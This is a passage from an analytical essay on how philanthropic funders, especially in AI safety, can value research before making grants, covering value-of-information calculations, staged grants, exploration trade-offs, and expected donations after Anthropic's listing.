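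This kind of spending has grown. In 2025 GiveWell made 18 grants, totalling about $39 million, specifically to improve later funding decisions (GiveWell, *Investing in Information for Greater Future Impact*, 2026). They included trials, pilots and early scoping work. One paid for a survey in six Indian cities to find out how much iron-fortified flour people were eating and who in each household ate it. GiveWell used the results when it decided to renew its support for Fortify Health, the charity that works with the flour millers. It doesn't say whether it would have renewed on the same terms without them. If it would have, the survey had no value for that decision.

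### A ceiling of 11.25 percent

In an entry for a GiveWell essay contest, Nolan, Rokebrand and Rao estimated the value of perfect information about five of GiveWell's top charities. They replaced the single numbers in GiveWell's models with ranges, repeatedly drew random values for all five charities, and each time assigned the money to the charity that came out best. The first columns of the table show the good done per $1,000, in units equal to doubling one person's consumption for a year.

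| Charity | Average | 95% range | Most of the budget worth spending to learn about this charity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Keller International | 61 | 47 to 82 | 0.75% |
| New Incentives | 52 | 14 to 117 | 10.3% |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 38 | 23 to 62 | 0.4% |
| Malaria Consortium | 32 | 20 to 45 | 0% |
| GiveDirectly | 3.6 | 1.7 to 6.8 | 0% |

Without research, the best choice is Helen Keller International, at 61.1 units. Picking the true winner each time adds 7.7, so the share of the budget that a funder could give up for perfect information is

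7.7 ÷ (61.1 + 7.7) ≈ 11 percent

or 11.25 percent before rounding. The same calculation for the foundation's choice between grants and training gives 12 ÷ 46, or 26 percent.

Nearly all the value of information comes from New Incentives, because it might be much better or much worse than the favourite. GiveDirectly's range is far below the top, so narrowing it wouldn't change how the money is allocated. Nolan had already found in *Value of Infomation, an example with GiveDirectly* that narrowing it has very little value.

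The 11.25 percent is an upper limit, for a study that would remove all doubt. Nolan and colleagues follow the consultant Douglas Hubbard's advice and suggest spending about a tenth of the limit, or 1.1 percent here. A commenter asked what justified the tenth and got no answer on the page. The tenth doesn't hold in general. In the foundation's example, the 80 percent survey is worth up to $1.5 million, well over half of the $2.6 million limit for perfect information.

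The estimate has other weaknesses. Nolan and colleagues let each charity's uncertainties vary separately, although several depend on the same moral judgements, such as how much a young child's life is worth compared with extra income. They think correcting this would probably lower the estimate. They also used worldwide averages, and expect that comparing charities country by country would raise it.

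The ceiling of 11.25 percent covers only five charities that GiveWell already knew well, so it doesn't show that GiveWell spends too much on research and evaluation, which Brown says receive 10 to 20 percent of its funding. Nolan and colleagues also ran a quick analysis of a charity outside the list, which treats and prevents childbirth injuries in Ethiopia, and found a ceiling of 17 percent for that charity alone. Funders usually have more to learn about options they have barely studied, which include most AI safety projects.

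### What counts as a good outcome

The formulas need every outcome in a single unit, and AI safety has no agreed unit. The New Incentives trial measured vaccinations rather than deaths, but GiveWell converted those into lives saved using rough estimates of how many unvaccinated children die and how well the vaccines work. Nobody has an accepted figure for how much a year of safety research lowers the risk from AI.

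The foundation avoided this problem by counting research-years, but it still has to decide whether a year by a newly trained researcher is worth as much as a year by an experienced one. If it counts for half as much, training is worth 10 if money is the bottleneck and 20 if people are, and the EVPI falls from 12 to 4. The survey's value falls from 6 to zero, because even if the survey finds that people are the bottleneck, the grants are worth 20.9 and the training only 17.3. Funders who value research-years differently can therefore disagree about whether the same survey is worth paying for.

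Health charities face a milder version of this problem. According to Brown, GiveWell's 2019 weights treated saving a child under five as 47 times as good as doubling someone's consumption for a year. A survey of people like those the charities serve put the figure at 143 by one method and 318 by another, and in 2020 GiveWell settled on 100. AI safety funders could also ask people to compare outcomes, such as a year of research and a law requiring testing, and see how much the answers differ. The differences might well be larger than in health, but funders would know which of their choices depend on them.

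### Whose probabilities to use

GiveWell's staff can base their guesses on earlier trials of similar programmes. The foundation's 0.6 rests on much less evidence, and two competent grantmakers could easily disagree about it. The value of the 80 percent survey depends heavily on who is right.

| Probability that money is the bottleneck | Best choice now | EVPI | EVSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Research grants | 3 | 0 |
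| 0.6 | Research grants | 12 | 6 |
| 0.5 | Either | 15 | 9 |
| 0.1 | Mentor training | 3 | 0 |

A grantmaker at 0.9 and a colleague at 0.1 disagree about where the money should go, yet neither thinks the survey is worth buying, because neither expects it to change their own mind enough. If the foundation gives both views equal weight, its probability is 0.5 and the survey is worth 9 research-years, more than in the original example. A foundation whose staff disagree should therefore agree on a single probability before calculating what a study is worth, rather than asking each person for a value and averaging the answers.

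The survey's 80 percent accuracy is also open to dispute, because nobody has established what the bottleneck was in earlier years, so past surveys can't be used to check it. Some respondents, such as training programmes, also have reasons to report a shortage of people. Suppose the survey still indicates a shortage of people 80 percent of the time when there is one, but also does so half the time when money is the real bottleneck. A result of "people" then lowers the foundation's probability that money is the bottleneck only to 0.48, just enough for it to switch, and the EVSI falls from 6 to 0.6. Before paying for more responses, the foundation should look for questions that are harder to answer strategically, such as how many qualified applicants each organisation rejected last year for lack of funds.

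### Funders who don't act on the answer

All these calculations assume that the funder will act on the evidence, which American cities often fail to do. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed 30 cities that had run 73 randomised trials of small changes to their communications with residents. The cities adopted the tested change in 27 percent of cases, and the strength of the evidence did not strongly predict which changes they adopted. The best predictor was whether the trial had altered a message the city already sent, which suggests inertia. Experts and practitioners had expected the cities to follow the evidence more closely than they did.

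Some of the changes presumably weren't worth adopting, so the 27 percent doesn't directly measure how often good evidence fails to persuade. A foundation with a few staff can change course more easily than a city government. But a funder may have promised money to current grantees, hired staff for a particular programme, or grown attached to a theory.

Rethink Priorities' *A Model Estimating the Value of Research Influencing Funders* puts a number on this problem. The expected benefit is roughly

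chance that the funder changes its grants × money it moves each year × extra good per dollar × years until it would have changed anyway

In an example from Rethink Priorities, a research project costs about $115,000, including the time to find a funder to work with. The funder gives away $1 million a year and now pays $1,000 to prevent the loss of one year of healthy life. The researchers hope to point it to programmes that do the same for $100. If the funder were certain to switch, a year of better grants would save 9,000 more healthy years. But the example assumes a 90 percent chance that the research justifies a change and a 30 percent chance that the funder then makes it. After small deductions for the chance of not finding a funder and the chance of being wrong, the expected gain is about 2,260 healthy years, at a research cost of roughly $50 each.

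That compares well with the $50 to $100 that, according to Rethink Priorities, GiveWell's recommended charities need for the same benefit. But the comparison depends on the 30 percent chance. At 15 percent, research costs about $100 per healthy year, and at 5 percent about $300. Rethink Priorities uses 95 to 99 percent in its animal welfare examples. It admits that the chance is difficult to forecast, and it has an interest in the answer because it sells this sort of research. Rethink Priorities also leaves out the cost to a funder of winding down old grants, and the likelihood that research will change fewer decisions once the obvious improvements have been made.

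The model also implies that the best funder to inform may not be the most careful one. Moving a funder from programmes that cost $20 per healthy year to ones that cost $10 gains 50 percent more healthy years per dollar than moving another from $6 to $5. In AI safety, a study of bottlenecks might therefore do more good by informing a large new donor with few specialist staff than by informing Coefficient, provided that the new donor reads it and is willing to change its plans.

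The same discount applies to the foundation's survey. The foundation has reason to switch only if the result is "people". If it would then switch 30 percent of the time, the survey is worth 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 research-years. Improving the survey's accuracy from 80 to 90 percent would raise this to 2.7, while ensuring that the foundation acts on the result would raise it to 6. Health economists have a standard way to compare the value of better information with the value of getting people to use what is already known. *What methods are currently available for incorporating implementation considerations within the economic evaluation of health technologies?* describes one such method, by Fenwick and colleagues.

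A funder is more likely to act on a result if it decides in advance what each possible result would mean. Before the New Incentives results arrived, GiveWell published a plan for how it would use them to update its estimates. The foundation could do the same on one page, stating that if the survey's answer is "people", the $10 million will move to mentor training unless a named person gives a written reason against it. If its board won't sign that page, the foundation should value the survey at much less than 6 research-years when deciding whether to buy it.

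## Whether to learn first or fund now

The survey takes time, and research that could have started must wait for it. In the choice between research grants and mentor training, the foundation expected 34 research-years if it funded grants at once and 40 if it surveyed the field first. Suppose the survey takes a year and the delay destroys a share d of the value. Waiting is better only if

40 × (1 − d) > 34

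so the two choices break even when delay costs 15 percent. The survey costs money too. If it takes 5 percent of the budget and the delay costs 10 percent, the foundation can expect

40 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 34.2

research-years, almost no gain for a year's wait. At the 20 percent a year by which the Center for AI Safety discounts later research, waiting yields 32 even if the survey is free.

Speed can matter more than accuracy. At the same prices, a two-month survey that is right 75 percent of the time yields about 36 research-years, slightly more than a year-long one that is right 85 percent of the time.

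Delay also harms some projects more than others. A course that starts every September loses nothing if the funder decides in June instead of March, but a researcher choosing between a grant and a job offer may take the job within a week. 80,000 Hours describes a grantmaker who first looks for the quickest reason to reject a proposal, so that he can spend his time on the strongest ones.

### Why AI safety has no GiveWell

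In September 2025, Trazzi asked in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* whether anyone publishes estimates of how much giving an AI safety group $10 million would lower the risk of extinction. Michael Dickens answered that nobody could do it with anything like GiveWell's rigour. He said a rough estimate was possible, but its author would have to make up the most important inputs, and readers who disagreed with them would get completely different results. He still thought people should make more of these estimates. Other commenters pointed to some that Nuño Sempere had made in 2021.

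Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and earlier at GiveWell, added that estimates in this field go out of date quickly. A research topic such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, can come into and go out of fashion within a few years. A group that works with one political party may lose most of its value after an election. GiveWell, by contrast, can use a study that took eight years from start to publication, because malaria changes slowly.

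The foundation can put a number on this. Suppose there is a probability s that the bottleneck has switched, from money to people or the reverse, since the survey. In the example,

value of an old survey = 6 × (1 − 2s)

If there is a 20 percent chance that the bottleneck switches, the survey is worth 3.6 research-years instead of 6, and at 50 percent it is worth nothing. Coefficient's diagnosis of its bottleneck changed between early 2025 and spring 2026, so 20 percent a year is not a pessimistic guess.

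Other commenters in Trazzi's discussion gave reasons that have more to do with people. Austin, of the funding platform Manifund, said that few people are good at this analysis and fewer still want to publish criticism in a field where everyone knows everyone. Large funders gain little by publishing their reasoning, since they will have money either way. Manifund was considering its own effort, but by April 2026 it had produced one analysis, of YouTube channels about AI safety, and was not preparing any others.

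Neel Nanda suggested first stating a worldview, such as a view of how soon dangerous AI will arrive, and then estimating what another $1 million would do if that view is right. Such an estimate should also last longer than a bare ranking, which has to be redone, because a reader can replace an outdated assumption and keep the rest. Publishing an estimate's inputs also makes errors easy to correct. After Dickens linked to his rough model of a test of how AI models treat animals, someone replied within about two hours that the test had cost roughly a tenth of what he had assumed.

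### Learning while the money works

The foundation can also learn from the grants themselves. The times in the table are rough guesses.

| Method | What the funder observes | How soon | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Whether a small version can hire staff, attract participants and finish its work | 3 to 12 months | Whether to pay for the full-sized project |
| Staged grant | Whether the grantee meets an agreed condition | 3 to 6 months | Whether to release the next payment |
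| Two approaches at once | Which gets further with the same money | about a year | Where to put the rest of the budget |
| Quick grants to unknown people | What each person produces | 2 to 6 months | Whom to back with a larger grant |

Take the choice between research grants and mentor training again. The foundation gives $1 million to each and, a year later, puts the other $8 million into whichever the results favour. The first $2 million produces 3.4 + 2.8 = 6.2 expected research-years. If the results identify the bottleneck as reliably as the survey did, and delay costs 10 percent, the total is

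6.2 + 0.8 × 40 × 0.90 = 35

This is better than funding the grants immediately (34) or waiting for the survey (34.2), because the money spent on learning also pays for research. But if the results would be right less than 75 percent of the time, the foundation should fund the grants immediately. Watching two small programmes for a year may not be that reliable, since one good or bad hire can determine how each turns out.

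Staging works best when a grant depends on an early event that anyone can check. The auditing organisation needs $3 million, has a 40 percent chance of getting access to an AI company, and is worth 5 units on average. Suppose the foundation first pays $500,000 for lawyers and negotiations, and promises the other $2.5 million if a company signs an access agreement. The expected cost falls to

$0.5 million + 0.4 × $2.5 million = $1.5 million

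for the same 5 units, so the value per dollar doubles, from 1.7 units per $1 million to 3.3. The catch is that a company would have to sign before the auditors have secure offices, perhaps on condition that they build them. If the missing money makes companies warier and cuts the chance of access to 30 percent, the plan still yields 3 units per $1 million.

80,000 Hours says grantmakers can consider guaranteeing further funding if a project reaches its milestones. The guarantee matters because a good auditor is unlikely to leave a secure job for six months' pay and a vague hope of renewal. The funder also has to define each milestone as precisely as a forecasting question, or the auditors may sign a worthless agreement just to get the money. Each stage also takes some of the grantmakers' time, which is already scarce.

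Quick grants can pay for themselves by identifying exceptional people to fund later. Say the foundation gives $20,000 each to 50 people it knows little about, $1 million in total, and two turn out to be exceptional. If it then gives those two $500,000 each, and that money does twice as much good as it would at the funding bar, the gain covers the original $1 million, even if the first 50 grants achieved nothing else. To recognise those two, the foundation should ask every recipient for a piece of finished work that an expert can judge in an hour.

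### Exploring and exploiting

Statisticians call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Exploring means funding a project partly to find out how good it is, and exploiting means funding whichever project looks best now.

Suppose a familiar kind of research does 3.6 units of good per $1 million. A new approach has a 20 percent chance of doing 6 and an 80 percent chance of doing 2.25, which averages 3. The first $1 million spent on the new approach is therefore expected to do 0.6 units less good than the familiar research would. If the new approach turns out well, each later $1 million spent on it does 2.4 units more than the familiar research would. The chance of that is 20 percent, so the expected gain is 0.48 units per later $1 million. The experiment is worth funding if its result will guide more than $1.25 million of later spending.

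A funder with a large budget and many years ahead should therefore spend a good deal on learning which projects are best, while one about to spend its last $1 million should fund whatever looks best now. A deadline has the same effect as a small budget. If the experiment takes two years and dangerous AI is three years away, the answer can guide only a little of the funder's spending.

What the foundation learns can also guide other donors' money. If the foundation publishes its results and a larger donor then allocates $100 million based on them, the expected gain is 48 units. This is a strong reason to explore shortly before other donors arrive, provided that they read the results.

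Grants that a funder can easily stop need less research beforehand. In the original example, the foundation irrevocably commits $10 million, and the survey is worth 6 research-years. Suppose it instead spends $2 million a year for five years and can see the true bottleneck after the first year. A wrong choice then affects only a fifth of the money, and the survey is worth 1.2 research-years. If delay reduces the value of the funding by 10 percent, waiting for the survey would lose 3.4 research-years, so the foundation should start funding now.

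Some grants have effects that can't be undone by stopping the payments. If a political campaign causes a backlash, cutting its funding doesn't end the backlash, and the staff of a new organisation don't get their old jobs back when its grant ends. The foundation should save its slow, careful investigations for these cases and approve a six-month research stipend after a phone call.

### Who is about to give

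The case for funding now depends partly on how much other donors will give later. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates, according to 80,000 Hours, that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year across all causes once Anthropic and OpenAI are publicly traded. If 5 percent of the lower figure went to AI safety, that would roughly double the $1.8 billion philanthropists plan to spend on the field in 2026.

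Anthropic listed on November 19, 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion, and its seven founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values this pledge at $112 billion. 80,000 Hours guesses that all philanthropic spending on AI safety up to mid-2026 came to less than $5 billion. Anthropic also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing price, into a Public Benefit Fund. It also matches its employees' gifts of shares.

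Very little of this is cash yet. The listing raised $81.3 billion, but nearly all of that went to the company. Existing shareholders sold 23.65 million shares for just under $2 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Employees could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35 percent after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must fix the number, price and date of each sale in advance, and many must then wait 60 days. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders can't sell most of theirs for a year.

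There seems to be no public total for what employees have donated since the listing, but Anthropic's accounts contain a small clue. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million and an adjusted profit of $2.46 billion, which excludes staff share awards and non-cash charitable contributions. Those two exclusions therefore total about $3 billion. So Anthropic has already given something, but much less than the headlines might suggest.

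In March the OpenAI Foundation pledged to grant $1 billion over the following year, according to *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026), and by early December it had already approved that much. It has also committed $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience, according to Taylor. At $1 billion a year, that would take 25 years, so either its giving will grow a lot or most of the money will arrive too late for anyone who expects dangerous AI soon. OpenAI has not gone public and may not before 2027.

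### Spending before they arrive

Suppose the new donors double the field's spending in 2027. With logarithmic returns, a dollar given then would do half as much good as a dollar given now. That 50 percent loss is far above the 15 percent at which the survey stops being worth the wait, so the foundation should spend at once. Coefficient seems to accept some version of this argument. According to KSL, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that it might grow a lot, partly because it wants to spend faster in response to these trends.

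But the 50 percent figure is too high for work that only has to be finished by a deadline, because the new donors then lower the value of early and late money alike. Early money has an advantage only if it can fund something that later money can't. The best candidates for early money are projects that take years to mature and help the field use money well, such as training mentors, managers and grantmakers.

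GiveDirectly is preparing in this way. Its recipients need mobile phones to receive cash, so it raised investment this year to build a supply chain for many more phones, at about $15 each. Without that work, a phone shortage might have delayed payments from a sudden large donation.

The argument also applies only to work that the newcomers will fund. Donors who made their money at an AI company may well be more willing to fund technical research than campaigns to restrict AI companies. If so, those campaigns will be just as short of money in 2028, and the foundation loses less by saving some money for them. Founders may also give to causes outside AI safety. KSL reports that, according to the US Treasury Secretary, at least one of Anthropic's founders will soon donate to the Trump Accounts children's savings programme.

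Some of the money may never arrive. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes. The fortunes may also shrink. In August, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reported that Anthropic was aiming for a value a third higher than the one it got. The shares closed 17 percent above the listing price on their first day, then fell by as much as 10 percent before trading opened on the second. A 10 percent fall from the listing price would cut the founders' pledge by about $11 billion, six times what all philanthropists plan to spend on AI safety this year.

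These donors' wealth also depends on how AI develops. If progress stalls, their shares will probably fall, but there will be more time to do the work. If progress speeds up, they may have enormous sums to give but very little time in which money can help. The second case is more worrying, and it is a reason to build the capacity to spend well now.

Holding shares can also beat giving early. In 2025 Anthropic let some employees sell up to $2 million of shares each, at a price that valued the company at $61.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The listing valued the company at about 24 times that. Even allowing for new shares issued since, someone who sold $2 million of shares to donate gave up well over $10 million. A fivefold gain would outweigh a 70 percent fall in what each dollar achieves. But nobody could have counted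 on that gain, and a donor with everything in one young company could have lost it all.

### What happened after FTX

Something similar happened in AI safety in 2022, when a charitable fund backed by FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, began making large grants and people left their jobs to work on projects they expected it to support. FTX went bankrupt that November and the money disappeared. The field then had roughly its old income but more people who needed salaries, so the funding bar rose. Hundreds of people may have been left without funding, though nobody seems to have counted them.

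If a field with enough money for 1,000 salaries hires another 500 people on a new donor's promise, and the donor fails to pay, a third of the 1,500 people will have to leave. Some will have given up careers they can't easily resume, and the next donor will find it harder to recruit.

FTX's wealth was partly a fraud, while anyone can look up the price of Anthropic's shares. But a real company can also lose most of its value, and that would hurt grantees just as much, even if the donor had been honest.

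The foundation can protect grantees at a modest cost. If a team needs $1 million a year, a grant for 18 months instead of 12 commits another $500,000 and gives the team six more months to look for other money. The foundation can also check whether each early grant would be worth making even if the new donors never came. Training a few more mentors probably would be, but doubling the number of junior fellows in the hope that someone else will employ them in 2028 probably wouldn't.

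### A model of spending over time

Cook and Corlouer's 2022 model, which divides spending between research and influence over AI developers, also calculates how fast to spend. It assumes that a single funder controls all the money for AI safety. Whatever the funder doesn't spend earns a return. Spending adds to the stocks of research and influence, which together determine how well prepared the world is, and the chance of a good outcome rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. The funder then picks the schedule that maximises

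the sum over all years of (chance that advanced AI arrives that year × chance of success with that year's preparedness)

after a discount for other catastrophes that could make the work pointless.

The user supplies when advanced AI is likely to arrive, how hard it will be to make safe, the return on savings, and how quickly the returns to spending diminish. Research and influence can also lose value over time, for example if funders have influence over AI developers that then fall behind. Influence can become more expensive as others compete for it.

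Under Cook and Corlouer's own guesses, the best schedule was to spend between 5 and 35 percent of capital a year during the 2020s. They estimated that the field was spending at most 3 percent. The best rate was highest if AI arrived around 2030 and was hard to make safe, and about 6.5 percent if it was equally hard but arrived around 2050. The choice of schedule mattered much more when AI arrived sooner. Compared with spending a steady 4 percent a year, the best schedule did 39 percent better with medium difficulty and arrival around 2030, but less than 2 percent better with high difficulty and arrival around 2050.

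A reviewer thought the approach was largely on the right track but found mistakes serious enough to make the numbers unreliable. One concerned a "fire alarm", a late warning after which the funder spends everything it has left. The model raised spending to a different power after the alarm so that returns would diminish at a different rate, but this made the comparison between the two periods depend on the unit of money. Suppose the powers are 0.5 and 0.3, and the funder spends $100 million in each period. Measured in millions, the spending is 100 and the results are 10 and 4. Measured in billions, it is 0.1 and the results are 0.32 and 0.50, so the second is now larger. One of the modellers accepted the criticism and planned to use the same power for both periods. He added that the error didn't affect the main results, because they assumed no spending after the alarm.

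Cook and Corlouer also acknowledge that the model handles research by outsiders poorly and keeps the rate of diminishing returns fixed. A commenter pointed out that it assumes an endless supply of projects, each slightly worse than the last, while a real funder might run out of good ones or damage its reputation by spending wildly. The inputs dated quickly. The original article listed the FTX Foundation among the funders it was meant to guide, and Cook and Corlouer later said an update should assume less money and an earlier arrival of advanced AI.

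The assumption of a single funder is now the hardest to defend. With several funders, each one's best schedule depends on what the others will do, so the calculation becomes a game that is much harder to solve. Coefficient's share is already shrinking, and thousands of Anthropic employees may soon make their own funding decisions. Before choosing a schedule, the foundation would probably learn more by asking Coefficient, Longview and a few of those employees what they plan to fund in 2027, which would take weeks rather than a year.
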